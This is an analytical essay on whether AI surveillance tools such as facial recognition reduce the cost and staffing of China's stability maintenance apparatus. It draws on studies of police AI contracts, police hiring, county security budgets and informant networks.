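# Does AI Free China's Stability Maintenance from Its Limits of Cost and Manpower?

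## What the stability maintenance trap is and why AI might end it

Stability maintenance (*weiwen* in Chinese) is the Chinese party-state's work to prevent and suppress protest, petitioning and dissent, and the term also covers the offices, budgets and targets that support this work. It became a separate policy field in the 1990s and 2000s, when land seizures, factory closures and evictions brought more people into conflict with local governments. Around 2010, several Chinese scholars argued that it had become a trap in which officials' efforts to suppress unrest produced more of it, which then required more money and staff. Chinese police have since bought cameras, databases and artificial intelligence (AI) software on a very large scale. These tools may only add to the burden and leave the trap in place, but if they reduce the money and staff needed to control unrest, the Communist Party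 may escape a pressure that its critics expected to force political reform.

### Who does the work, and why one protest can end a career

The party directs stability maintenance through its political-legal committees, which supervise the police, prosecutors and courts from the centre down to the county. *The Dilemma of Stability Preservation in China* (Feng 2013) describes China as the only major country with stability offices at every level of government in addition to its ordinary agencies of social control. *Stability maintenance at the grassroots* (Benney 2013) reports that each office has only five to ten official staff, often on transfer from other duties, who rely on informers and volunteers for news of trouble.

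Many people outside those offices also do this work. *The Machinery of Stability Preservation* (Xu and Li, 2011), an article in the Chinese magazine Caijing, describes Yun'an, a farming county of 317,000 people in Guangdong province. The county's budget supported more than 6,700 people, including village cadres, and over 1,800 of them had some part in stability maintenance. One village of 1,380 residents had four such people.

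Much of their effort goes into stopping petitions. Petitioning is the legal practice of taking a complaint to a government "letters and visits" office. People who get no answer in their county can take it to the provincial capital or Beijing. The sociologist Ying Xing, whom Xu and Li interviewed, saw a contradiction in central leaders keeping the petition system as a check on local officials while ordering those officials to keep petitioners at home.

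The order has force because of how superiors grade officials. Under a rule from 1991, social order is a "one-vote veto" target, meaning that failure on it can cancel an official's other achievements. Feng lists two failures that count, a "mass incident" (the official term for a collective protest) and a petition to a higher level of government. Either can block a promotion. Ching (2010), in *To stem social unrest, Beijing should learn to watch less, listen more*, reported that grassroots leaders were told to have zero outbreaks and that a single outbreak would veto everything.

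A speech quoted by Xu and Li shows how finely counties could be graded. In March 2007, the official in charge of political-legal work in Song County, Henan province, went through the year's figures with colleagues. Sixty-five people had gone to Beijing to petition, in 25 incidents. Only one incident ended in a registered complaint, but it was enough to put the county ninth in its prefecture's ranking. The official concluded that paying people off was only an economic expense, whereas failing to pay would damage one's political future.

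### How the trap works

A team of sociologists led by Sun Liping at Tsinghua University in Beijing gave the best-known account of the trap in April 2010. *Costs of maintaining stability in China* (Kelly, 2010) summarised it for foreign readers, as did Ching.

The trap begins with an ordinary dispute. Most of the conflicts that the Tsinghua team examined were over seized farmland, forced evictions, unpaid wages and labour rights, and became political only when officials mishandled them. Residents facing a developer could not negotiate as a group, so they had no quiet way to get a better price. When they protested instead, the local government had to worry about the veto. It could respond quickly by using force or by buying off the protesters with its "stability funds".

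Neither remedy addresses the cause of the dispute. People also learned a rule of thumb from the payments, which Kelly quotes: "a major fuss for a major settlement; a small fuss for a small settlement". Those who made no fuss got nothing. Developers learned that the local government would deal with angry residents for them, and the Tsinghua team described stability maintenance as a tool for predatory evictions.

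Using force to maintain stability creates new complaints, as Yu Jianrong, a scholar of social conflict at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in a 2012 essay that appears in English as The China Story's *China's Rigid Stability*. Officials intercepted petitioners, deleted their case files and sent some of them to labour camps. These measures did not solve the original problem and pushed petitioners towards more extreme tactics.

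Feng also reports that townships and counties had to raise part of their stability spending themselves, commonly through fines, fees and the sale or lease of collective land, which are the very things people protest about. Xie (2013), in *Rising Central Spending on Public Security and the Dilemma Facing Grassroots Officials*, describes an older form of the same mechanism in the police. In the 1990s, county police bureaus in the poor provinces of Qinghai and Ningxia covered 40 per cent of their annual spending with fines, and police often preferred to investigate cases that would bring in money. A 2003 reform was meant to end this by funding the police fully from government budgets. But the new central grants usually required matching local money, and poorer local governments fell back on land sales and fines to raise it.

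An invented case shows how the steps connect. A county takes a field from a farmer, Mrs Lin, and pays her 15,000 yuan less than the law requires. The county court will not hear her case, so she takes a train to Beijing to petition. The county spends 20,000 yuan to bring her home, the minimum cost of a petitioning case in the capital according to a Yun'an official who spoke to Xu and Li. Guards then lock her in a guesthouse for a week. She returns to Beijing to complain about the detention as well as the land, and the county spends another 20,000 yuan. The county's party secretary, who faces a promotion review soon, pays her 50,000 yuan to promise to stay at home. The county has now spent 90,000 yuan on a dispute worth 15,000. Ten neighbours who had accepted the low price hear about the payment and buy train tickets to Beijing. The county hires people to watch the railway station and sells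 another field to pay them.

### Rigid stability

*Rigid Stability*, a lecture by Yu (2009), argues that the political system leaves officials no room to tolerate even a few protests. Yu uses the term "rigid stability" for an order that looks firm but carries great risk. Its rulers hold power exclusively, aim for absolute calm, and rely on state force and on control of ideology and organisations. They therefore treat every march or strike as disorder. Independent courts, unions and associations could absorb such conflicts, but they are weak or absent, so the government becomes a party to every dispute. Beijing presses the counties to keep order, the counties press residents, and residents put pressure back on Beijing by petitioning there.

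Yu did not think China was near revolt. In the 2009 lecture, Yu estimated that more than 80 per cent of protests were attempts to defend specific rights and interests, and that land accounted for over 60 per cent of rural problems. The protesters wanted redress and had no plan to replace the government. Yu worried instead that an order without any buffer has to be held in place by constant pressure, at a rising cost, and could fail suddenly if the pressure slackened.

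In *Tsinghua Professor: China Is Heading to Accelerated Social Decay* (2011), an article that many Chinese websites carried, Sun argued that leaders had overestimated the risk of unrest and that stability maintenance had become a way to protect vested interests. A later Tsinghua report with Sun as chief author repeated the charge, and Chinese websites took down a newspaper summary of it within hours, according to China Media Project's *We Must Be Alert to ‘Becoming Obsessed With Feeling the Stones’* (2012). The difference between Yu and Sun matters for AI. If leaders are stuck in a costly arrangement they would like to leave, as Yu's view implies, cheaper tools may help them leave it, but if powerful groups profit from the arrangement, as Sun argued, cheaper tools let them expand it.

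### How well the figures support the trap

Critics at the time relied heavily on the security budget. The Tsinghua team put it at 514 billion yuan for 2010, up 8.9 per cent after a 16 per cent rise the year before, and Ching compared this with a defence budget of 516.6 billion. Actual spending was higher. According to Wu Zhongmin's essay on social justice, *以社会公正奠定社会安全的基础*, China spent 551.8 billion yuan on public security in 2010 and 533.3 billion on defence, making 2010 the first year in which internal security cost more than defence. The 2011 budgets were 624.4 billion for security and 601.2 billion for defence. Xie's series starts at 134.8 billion in 2002, so security spending had roughly quadrupled in eight years. Local governments paid 70 to 80 per cent of it. Ching reports that keeping order could take up to 15 per cent of a province's expenditure in the north-eastern rust belt.

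These totals are weaker evidence for the trap than the critics wanted, because they include ordinary policing, the courts, the prosecutors and the paramilitary People's Armed Police. Xie left the special stability funds out of the analysis because they were too small to matter. Some of the rise must also reflect the 2003 reform, which used the budget to cover costs that the police had been covering with fines. Local evidence for the trap is better, such as the Song County speech or the 20,000 yuan that Yun'an expected to spend on a single petitioner.

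Protest figures have similar problems. Xie gives 8,700 mass incidents in 1993 and 127,000 in 2008. Ching cites an official figure of about 87,000 for 2005, the last that the police ministry released, and an estimate from Yu of about 90,000 a year since 2007. Feng, drawing on Sun, puts the average at about 500 a day, or some 180,000 a year. Protests clearly increased, but estimates for roughly the same years differ by a factor of two. Protests and budgets could also have risen together simply because a fast-changing society had more conflicts and the state spent more to contain them. For there to be a trap, control itself must cause some of the protest. The accounts of detained petitioners and of payoffs support that claim, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

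Some scholars thought the system worked better than its reputation suggested. Benney studied 65 cases in which stability offices helped to settle disputes, mostly small ones, and argued that the offices could help as well as hinder conflict resolution. The cases came from Chinese media reports, which probably favour success stories. In *China at the Tipping Point?*, the political scientist Chen (2013) argued that the system sometimes worked in the short term but cost too much to last and was likely to encourage unruly behaviour. Yet in a separate memo, Chen listed protests that had succeeded. Peasants made officials cancel illegitimate fees, retirees from state firms won compensation, and city residents stopped the building of chemical plants. Chen thought that giving way to such protests had helped the regime survive.

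So a payoff can be a real settlement as well as a bribe, and the trap does not apply to every dispute. The prediction that the system could not last has also not come true so far. The party still governs in 2026, and its security budget has kept growing. The idea of the trap is more useful for explaining why control is so expensive than for predicting collapse.

### The four things AI would have to change

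Complaints about stability maintenance tended to combine several problems. In the policy report *摒弃压力维稳 规范政府角色*, an institute at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (2010) listed heavy burdens of money, materials and manpower, but also blamed the system for making some local officials act recklessly and others not act at all. Separating these problems helps in judging AI's effect on them.

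Governments reach the cost limit when they can no longer pay for the control they want. The limit constrains places like Yun'an most, which had 199 million yuan of its own revenue in 2009 and needed another 80 million from higher levels of government to function. Software could ease this limit if a camera could replace several watchers for less than their wages.

Stability maintenance reaches its manpower limit when there are too few police, officials and helpers to watch and handle everyone the authorities consider a risk. Xu and Li describe a bus that left Beijing for Hunan in March 2011, during the annual session of the national legislature. It carried eleven petitioners and eighteen people to take them home: three officials, fourteen guards and a driver. The head of one local court told the two reporters that all its young male judges took turns intercepting petitioners in Beijing. Money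 alone does not remove this limit, because judges cannot hear cases while they are on this duty.

The agent problem is that the people who carry out control have interests of their own. They may shirk, steal, hide bad news, abuse their tools or refuse orders. *Escaping the Stability Quagmire Starts with Desensitization* (Liang and Gao, 2010), an interview with Yu for a newspaper of the state news agency Xinhua, opens with two scandals from that year in which officials cited stability as their reason for withholding information. Officials in Hunan had hidden test results that showed carcinogens in cooking oil, and officials in a Henan county had refused to release a list of the people killed by a tick-borne disease. Yu added that local governments could use stability to coerce the central government, because superiors felt forced to forgive illegal acts that kept the peace.

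One of the trap's four parts is the grievance loop, in which suppression leaves disputes unresolved and creates new ones. It is the part least related to what cameras do.

Removing the limits of cost and manpower would not necessarily remove the agent problem or the grievance loop. Suppose a camera at the station recognises Mrs Lin and alerts an officer, who turns her back at the platform. The county saves the 20,000 yuan and needs no escort. But Lin is still owed 15,000 yuan, and the party secretary, who still fears the veto, can now easily stop any petitioner, including one whose complaint is about the secretary. Cheaper control could even make matters worse. The county has a reason to settle a 15,000 yuan dispute when a trip to Beijing costs it 20,000 yuan, but it loses that reason if it can stop the trip for 200 yuan.

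AI might weaken the loop without resolving any grievances. Protest spreads partly because people see that it pays. If AI let the police stop every petitioner at the platform, officials would not need to buy anyone off, and Lin's neighbours would have no success to copy. They would protest less, but they would still be as badly paid for their land as before.

### Two expectations

Those who expect AI to strengthen state control start from the fact that machines don't need sleep. In a 2017 article on the national camera network, quoted in Liyanage's *Tyranny of City Brain* (2024), two writers in the Chinese magazine People's Weekly compared 50,000 surveillance cameras to 50,000 sleepless police officers who remember the faces of passers-by. The network had 20 million cameras at the time. Liyanage points out that this many cameras are of little use while people have to watch the footage, and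 argues that AI removes the bottleneck by analysing the images as they arrive.

The argument is that AI could do more than watch without tiring. A copy of a program costs almost nothing, so a poor county could in principle have the same surveillance software as Shanghai. Software has no promotion or relatives' business interests to protect, and it cannot steal from a stability fund. A county would also find it harder to doctor records sent straight to Beijing than records handled by its own officials. If all this is right, AI reduces the agent problem as well as the limits of cost and manpower. The argument is weakest after detection, because someone still has to decide who goes on the watch list, visit them, and choose between a settlement and detention, and that person is still judged by the same grading system.

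The first reason for the opposing expectation is that some people make a living from stability maintenance. Xu and Li described a market that had grown up around petitioners by 2011. After the central government closed 625 of the Beijing liaison offices that had handled interceptions, local governments turned to private security companies. One of them, Anyuanding, had held contracts with departments of 19 provincial-level governments. The companies charged 200 to 400 yuan per person for "stability control", the same amount for restraint, and an additional fee for transport. Officials, brokers and guards all stood to gain from a larger market, and they began to label unrelated matters as stability maintenance to collect more money.

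If camera makers and software firms take the place of the escort companies, the result may be called a techno-security complex, made up of the police agencies, officials and technology firms that gain from security spending and have reason to keep it growing. On this view, the technology adds to the old apparatus instead of replacing it, because cameras need maintenance and upgrades, and people must respond to their alerts. A police bureau that has bought a system for finding threats will also want to show that it finds some. Sun's complaint about vested interests is consistent with this view. But a techno-security complex could also profit from tools that do make control cheaper, so its profits do not show that the technology fails.

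Each expectation implies different facts, and they need not all fall on one side.

| | AI is ending the trap if | AI is deepening the trap if |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | spending per person watched falls and the total levels off | new systems add to budgets and replace little |
| Manpower limit | the same coverage takes fewer police and helpers | hiring continues, or alerts create new posts |
| Agent problem | officials abuse their powers and hide bad news less often | officials turn the new tools to their own ends |
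| Grievance loop | fewer disputes arise, or more of them end in a settlement | old disputes persist and the tools provoke new ones |

Some of these measures can mislead. Spending per person watched falls almost automatically once cameras film everyone in a city, even if the budget doubles, so the cost of handling each person on a watch list is a better guide. Police numbers can shrink while contractors and auxiliaries take over the work. Protest counts are the least reliable measure, because protests become rarer both when people have less to complain about and when police prevent them. Petitions, lawsuits and opinion surveys measure disputes more directly, although the number of petitions also falls when the state stops petitioners at the station.

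## Facial recognition contracts, police hiring and security spending

The case that AI can free stability maintenance from its limits of cost and manpower depends on showing that software reduces unrest and does so with fewer people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested both claims for facial recognition, the software that matches a face on camera to a name in a database. It found that facial recognition reduced unrest and that police departments hired slightly fewer officers after buying it. A second study, on county budgets, found that digital surveillance raised security spending.

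### The contracts and the unrest data

Beraja and colleagues took 2,997,105 government contracts, signed between 2013 and 2019, from a Chinese Ministry of Finance database. They matched the sellers to a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software, and found 28,023 contracts between these firms and public security buyers. In one contract, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

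"Public security" here includes police departments, border control, political-legal committees and stability maintenance offices, but also "smart city" and urban management departments, some of which may use their cameras mainly for traffic. The main analysis covers purchases by prefectures, the level of government between province and county.

To measure unrest, the economists used GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. They obtained 9,267 events in China from 2014 to 2020 and divided them into protests, demands (for aid or a change of policy, for example) and threats (such as to boycott). Only about a quarter were protests.

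The data contain about 1,300 events a year, whereas Yu Jianrong estimated some 90,000 mass incidents a year from 2007. Beraja and colleagues argue that the data are still usable because Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and counts based on Radio Free Asia are very similar. News reports can track rises and falls even if they miss most events, but they would mislead if police with better surveillance also became better at keeping protests out of the news. The economists found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, and inferred that censorship did not produce the pattern.

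### After unrest, police buy AI

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), its purchases of public security AI rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The result held after Beraja and colleagues accounted for local output, population and government revenue, so it does not simply reflect big, rich cities having more unrest and buying more AI. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, peaked in the quarter after it and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

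Another factor could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, such as a building boom that led to evictions and also raised local government revenue. The economists therefore looked only at unrest they could attribute to the weather, because a thunderstorm can keep people at home but does not otherwise give police a reason to buy software. Weather-driven unrest also led to more purchases, by about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

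This much is consistent with the claim by critics of stability maintenance that unrest leads to spending. A single protest can end an official's career, so officials have good reason to buy equipment after a first protest.

### Whether the purchases reduce unrest

Places with more unrest buy more AI, so they would probably still have more protests than quiet places even if the software worked well. Simply comparing places with and without AI would therefore be misleading. Beraja and colleagues used the weather again to avoid this problem.

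Suppose strikes are spreading across China and workers in four cities are owed wages. Two of the cities have bought a lot of facial recognition and two have bought very little. In each pair, one city has clear skies and the other has storms. Without AI, the clear city will usually have more unrest than the stormy one. If AI helps the police, that gap should be smaller in the pair that bought a lot of facial recognition. The cities don't need to start with the same level of unrest, because the method compares how much unrest varies with the weather.

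The real calculation was more complicated. The economists took 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder, wind and visibility, and combined them with each other and with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. A statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted unrest. The result is a score for how favourable a prefecture's weather was to unrest in a given quarter. Leaving out the adjustments for each prefecture's usual level of unrest and for nationwide changes over time, they then estimated:

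unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI)

Here "AI" means all the public security AI the prefecture had bought by the previous quarter, and every quantity is in standard deviations. In the basic version, b is 0.92 and c is −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable than usual adds 0.92 standard deviations of unrest. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the same weather adds 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a quarter less.

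Two earlier drafts of the study reported that AI halved the effect of the weather. In the published version, only AI and cameras together produced a reduction that large. Cameras alone had no clear effect, which supports the argument that footage is of little use without a way to analyse it.

In ordinary weather, the same estimates show about a quarter of a standard deviation more unrest in places with a lot of both AI and cameras, most likely because places with growing trouble buy more equipment. The equipment is associated with less unrest only when the weather is at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable than average. AI and cameras have therefore not been shown to halve unrest overall.

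Prefectures that buy a lot of police software may also differ from others in ways that calm protest. Beraja and colleagues checked several of these differences. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks did not weaken the effect of the weather on protest, so a general taste for new technology does not explain the result. Nor did the effect depend on how much unrest the prefecture had recently had, or on how likely its leader was to win promotion. Accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. The checks do not cover informants or neighbourhood patrols, which a worried police chief might have expanded at the same time.

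Still, this is better evidence than the critics of 2010 had for their side. They argued that control breeds protest, but here more control was followed by less visible protest, at least for a few years. The study does not measure whether anyone recovered wages or land. The workers in the clear city may have stayed at home because they feared a camera would identify them.

The fear of surveillance may also fade. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people in China follow rules because they police themselves and watch one another, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reassess the risk of disobeying. They studied everyday compliance rather than protest. If protesters learn in the same way, police will still need staff to act on what the cameras show.

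### How many officers the software replaces

Beraja and colleagues also studied police hiring, using job listings from OffCN, a private Chinese firm that provides services for public sector recruitment. They sorted about 15,500 kinds of police post into field jobs, such as street patrol, and desk jobs. The average local department hired 32 people a year, 14 of them for desk jobs.

A year after a department bought facial recognition, it hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new hires went to desk jobs. The published article describes this result without the numbers, which are in the first draft by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021). The coefficient for hiring is −0.069, with both hires and contracts on a scale that behaves much like a logarithm, so 1 per cent more contracts is associated with roughly 0.069 per cent fewer hires.

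When contracts double, hiring is multiplied by 2 to the power of −0.069, or 0.953, a fall of about 4.7 per cent. In a department that hires 32 people a year, that is 1.5 people. The share of desk jobs rises by 1.7 percentage points, which is the coefficient of 0.025 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693). The table applies the same formulas to a tenfold increase in contracts, which is a large extrapolation.

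| AI contracts | New hires a year | Field posts | Desk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 32 | 18 | 14 |
| Twice as many | 30.5 | 16.6 | 13.9 |
| Ten times as many | 27.3 | 13.8 | 13.5 |

Almost all the police jobs lost are on the street. This makes sense because the software can search a crowd for a face, but a person still has to check the match and decide what to do about it.

The estimate is imprecise, with a usual margin of error that runs from about 0.3 to 2.7 fewer hires when contracts double. In the second draft, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2022) measured hiring differently and found that one standard deviation more contracts went with 0.072 standard deviations fewer hires. That is about six fewer people in a prefecture, where the average was 59 hires a year. This estimate also points to less hiring, but if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result this large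 more than one time in twenty. That draft has stronger statistical evidence for the move towards desk jobs.

Some of the fall in hiring may have occurred because departments that spent money on contracts had less left for wages, rather than because software was doing officers' work. The economists controlled for the prefecture's revenue, but that is not the same as the police budget. The shift in hiring towards desk jobs is some evidence that software did replace officers' work, since a department that was merely short of money would have no obvious reason to favour those jobs.

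Even if the whole effect is substitution, it is small relative to the size of a police force. A department with 1,000 officers that doubled its contracts and hired 1.5 fewer people every year would, after ten years, have 15 fewer officers than otherwise, or 1.5 per cent. That difference would not have removed the manpower limit that local governments complained about around 2010.

Beraja and colleagues counted contracts but did not compare their price with the wages saved, so it is unclear whether the department saves money. The average prefecture signed about seven public security AI contracts a year. Doubling that number means seven more contracts and about 2.8 fewer hires (4.7 per cent of 59), or roughly two and a half extra contracts for each officer not hired. An officer draws a salary for decades, so the savings build up, but the systems also need maintenance and replacement.

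The hiring figures also cover only police officers' posts, leaving out the auxiliaries, informants, private guards and neighbourhood workers who help them with stability maintenance. Most of the escorts on the 2011 bus to Hunan were guards, and halving or doubling the number of guards would probably not have changed the number of police vacancies. A department could also hire fewer officers and more auxiliaries, which would look like a saving in these data.

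Xinjiang, where the authorities combined predictive software with mass police recruitment, has less weight in the study than its surveillance would suggest, because the main analysis excludes contracts signed by provincial governments. In Xinjiang, these make up almost 40 per cent of public security AI contracts.

### What surveillance did to county budgets

Unlike *AI-tocracy*, *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examines total government spending on security in Chinese counties. It begins with a theory of why better information should change a budget.

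Rulers can keep people from protesting by repressing them or by giving them benefits, which Xu calls co-optation. They can aim either method at particular people or apply it to everyone. Xu argues that stable dictatorships rarely rely on repressing everyone, because doing so damages the economy, can draw foreign sanctions and may turn the population and part of the elite against the ruler. Rulers also have reasons not to pay off opponents one by one. The total cost grows with each person paid, and committed opponents demand large payments. People who get nothing resent those who do and may protest in turn. Neither side can trust the other to keep the bargain, because the government can stop paying once the danger has passed and an opponent can take the money and protest again.

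Chinese counties were doing exactly this when they bought off petitioners, and the Tsinghua sociologists had seen some of the same drawbacks.

That leaves targeted repression and benefits for everyone, such as welfare and public services. Xu divides discontented citizens into a few radicals, who organise protests, and many moderates, who might join them. Arresting the radicals would be cheaper than satisfying the whole population, but the ruler often doesn't know who they are, because people hide their opinions when they fear punishment. So the ruler pays for public services so that the moderates don't join the radicals' protests.

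Suppose a county has 1,000 discontented residents, 20 of whom could organise a protest. A new clinic and an irrigation scheme would cost 10 million yuan and satisfy most of the other 980. Watching or detaining the 20 organisers would cost 2 million yuan, but the police can identify only 5 of them, and the other 15 are enough to start a protest. The county therefore builds the clinic and the irrigation scheme. Once surveillance lets the police identify 18 of the 20, the 2 million yuan option works, and the county no longer needs the clinic and irrigation scheme to keep order.

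Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national digital surveillance system that the police ministry proposed in 1998 and the central government began to fund in 2001. Its first phase consisted mainly of population databases, internet surveillance and tools for tracking identity cards. The second concentrated on street cameras, and facial recognition came later. The ministry introduced the project in phases, so some counties had a working system before others.

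Xu could therefore compare the change in counties that had completed the system with the change in counties that had not yet done so. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the difference between those changes is the effect of surveillance. The main risk is that the ministry may have chosen counties where it expected trouble and spending would have risen anyway. To address this, Xu accounted for earlier conditions in each county and compared counties with similar histories.

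After the system arrived, counties spent more on public security and arrested more political activists. They also spent less on welfare and agriculture and provided fewer other public goods. Xu concludes that citizens are worse off when a dictatorship gains more information about them.

The budget figures could have a more ordinary explanation. Some of the extra security spending must have paid for the system itself and its operators. A poor county may also have cut its irrigation budget to raise matching funds for a central police grant, without deciding that services were no longer needed to keep order. The rise in arrests is harder to explain this way, and it is the best evidence that counties used the system as the theory predicts. The reason for the budget changes matters less to whether AI removes the cost limit, since either way the new technology came on top of existing security spending.

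### Whether the two studies conflict

One study found that police departments hired fewer people after they bought AI, and the other found that counties spent more on security after they got digital surveillance. Both can be right, because security budgets also pay for equipment, detention and contractors, so they can rise while police hiring falls. The studies also covered different technologies. The first measured new police posts, mostly in the years when police used facial recognition, while the second measured whole security budgets under a project that began with databases and internet monitoring.

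Economics also gives a reason to expect both results. When something becomes cheaper, people often buy so much more of it that their total spending rises. For example, a county might spend 20,000 yuan a year tracking each of the 100 people on its watch list, for a total of 2 million. If software cut the cost to 8,000 yuan per person, the county would save 1.2 million by keeping the same list. But officials still answer for every petitioner who reaches Beijing, so they might extend the list to 400 people and spend 3.2 million. The budget would then be 60 per cent larger, even though tracking each person would take less money and labour than before.

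Neither study measured the cost of handling one person, so this remains an inference. But it follows from Xu's theory, in which better information makes targeted repression more worthwhile, so rulers use more of it. It also means that a growing security budget does not prove that the technology has failed to make control cheaper.

The critics of 2010 treated the security budget as the cost of stability, while Xu also counts the services that governments provide to keep people content. If a county adds 2 million yuan to its security budget and drops a 10 million yuan clinic, for example, its total spending on order falls by 8 million yuan. Surveillance could therefore ease the cost limit even as the security budget rises, but residents would go without the clinic.

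The same change could make grievances worse. Residents lose services, and the people most likely to organise a complaint risk arrest. A government that can find the organisers also has less need to give way to protests. If such concessions helped the party survive, as Chen thought, the party may lose that source of support as it gains a new means of control. Xu studied general public services rather than settlements with protesters, so it is unclear whether counties also became less willing to settle disputes.

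### How police contracts improved the software

The tools changed during these years, partly because the police were paying for them. Beraja and colleagues followed firms before and after their first contract with a public security buyer in a prefecture where recent unrest had been above the median. Over the next two years, such a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of these products, such as a visual recognition system for shops, were for commercial customers, and three or four were for governments.

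Security contractors might produce more products because any government contract helps a firm, or because governments choose firms that were about to grow. The contractors had not been growing faster than other firms before they won their contracts. The economists also compared them with firms in places with as much unrest whose first contract came from a non-security public body, such as a hospital or school. The security contractors produced between four and ten more products than these firms over two years, depending on the method. The lowest estimates adjust for the size of the firm and the contract, and one of those is too imprecise to rule out no difference.

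Money and data are both likely reasons for the difference. A firm that works for the police may gain access to huge numbers of faces and hours of video, and can use what it learns from them in products for other customers. Security contracts also roughly tripled the chance that a firm would begin to export, although only about 1 per cent of the firms with such contracts exported at all. Firms without contracts did not seem to suffer.

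Together, these results describe a cycle in which unrest leads to police contracts, the contracts help firms develop more software, and the software helps the police contain unrest. The economists call a regime sustained by this cycle an "AI-tocracy". They add that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI, and that repression is not the main source of the country's success in AI.

The cycle could eventually ease the cost limit, because local governments that buy later get software that earlier police contracts helped pay for. The study does not show that this has happened, because it counts software releases regardless of quality and does not track what police paid for the same capability from year to year. The cycle also gives firms a commercial interest in the state staying worried about unrest.

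Both studies describe technology that governments bought before 2020, and its age matters most for the hiring result. Facial recognition then produced matches that desk officers had to interpret. Newer AI systems that can read case files and draft reports could take over part of that desk work, so the saving in police posts may now exceed 1.5 hires a year. People would still have to visit petitioners at home and accompany them back from Beijing.

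## The informants and neighbourhood workers who watch listed people

Figures on police vacancies and security budgets leave out most of the people who watch petitioners and dissidents. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues that Chinese surveillance depends on these people and the party organisation that directs them. Cameras and software extend their reach, but in Pei's view China comes close to total surveillance because it has "the human infrastructure needed to make good use of these tools", as quoted by Perry in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*. If Pei is right, AI will have trouble removing the manpower limit, because most of the work begins after the police have found someone.

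The Communist Party began building its network of informants in 1949, when it had plenty of people but almost no equipment. Pei told WBUR in *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024) that local police in the 1980s had no cameras to photograph crime scenes, and that advanced surveillance technology arrived only about 15 years before the interview.

### The two watch lists and the informants

The police run the "key population" list. It consists mostly of former prisoners, who stay on it for five years after their release, along with drug users and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement the party has banned. Pei told Behuniak (2024), in *Professor Minxin Pei on his book "The Sentinel State"*, that only about 3 per cent of the people on the list count as political threats.

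Local officials draw up a separate, more political list of "key individuals", which includes repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of underground churches. Their identity numbers go into a national database, and when one of these people arrives in another city, the system alerts the police there. Pei has never seen a government document that explains how this list works.

In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that the two lists together cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1 per cent of the population. China also has between 9.8 and 15.4 million general informants, who report to local party organisations and are mostly unpaid. This figure excludes police informants. The police like to recruit taxi drivers, street cleaners and security guards, who see other people come and go.

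Some informants volunteer for the rewards. A student, for example, may get party membership or a place at a good graduate school. Others, such as taxi drivers who need a new licence every year, find it hard to refuse.

### How firm the estimates are

Most Chinese police material is secret, so Pei worked from the yearbooks that most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level jurisdictions publish about their achievements. These sometimes disclose how many informants or key individuals a jurisdiction has, and Pei applied the local proportions to the whole country. The informant estimate is 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of 1.4 billion people.

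A national figure of this kind can rest on data from very few places. *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei, 2024) estimates the size of the political police, the units within the ordinary police that deal with dissent. The city of Puyang in Henan province had 40 such officers in 1993, or 2.4 per cent of its police, and a district of Urumqi had 24 in 2012, or 5.7 per cent. From limited data like these, Pei assumed a national share of 3 to 5 per cent, or 60,000 to 100,000 officers in a police force of about two million.

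Pei's total for the watch lists also varies between interviews. He gave Behuniak a figure of 8 to 12 million and WBUR about 15 million, while Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, cites 0.76 to 0.91 per cent of the population, or 10.6 to 12.7 million. These figures all fall between about 0.5 and 1.1 per cent of the population, a range precise enough for most purposes here.

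Perry finds that the book agrees closely with an earlier study of surveillance in China and communist Bulgaria by the political scientist Martin Dimitrov. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both authors used yearbooks and internal documents, so both would be misled if local governments exaggerated. Much of the material is also old, because Chinese governments disclosed more in the 1990s and early 2000s than they do now. The material is therefore better evidence of how the network grew than of how much work software has since taken over.

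The number of informants is a poor guide to how much they do. Local reports imply an average of 0.4 pieces of information per informant, so at least 60 per cent of informants must have reported nothing. Local officials pass on only about a quarter of what they receive. About 3 per cent of what informants report is "enemy intelligence" on targets such as dissidents and banned religious groups. The rest is mostly about the public mood, such as complaints about house prices.

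Officials can also easily inflate the count. When Xintai in Shandong province tried out a new system of neighbourhood management, it made every taxi driver and street cleaner in the county seat an "information reporter", according to China Change's *Urban Grid Management and Police State in China* (2013).

This is a problem for Pei's thesis, since informants who report nothing contribute little to surveillance. Pei replies that they still deter people, because someone who suspects a colleague is an informant will be reluctant to organise a protest with them. This is plausible, but a camera that nobody monitors could deter people too.

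### Why China needs fewer secret police than East Germany did

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had one full-time employee for every 165 people. The Soviet KGB had one officer for every 595. To match the Stasi's ratio, China would need about 8.5 million secret police, more than four times its entire uniformed force. It has one political police officer for every 14,000 to 23,000 people, not counting the Ministry of State Security, which mainly watches people with foreign connections.

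China manages with so few political police because it divides the work among many organisations, which Pei calls "distributed surveillance". The political police investigate organisers and leave routine checks to ordinary police stations. Universities, state firms and neighbourhood committees watch their own members, and the party's political-legal committees coordinate them all. This costs less than employing millions of secret police. It also protects the leadership from one form of the agent problem, in which a single agency that held all the files and ran all the informants could turn on the party.

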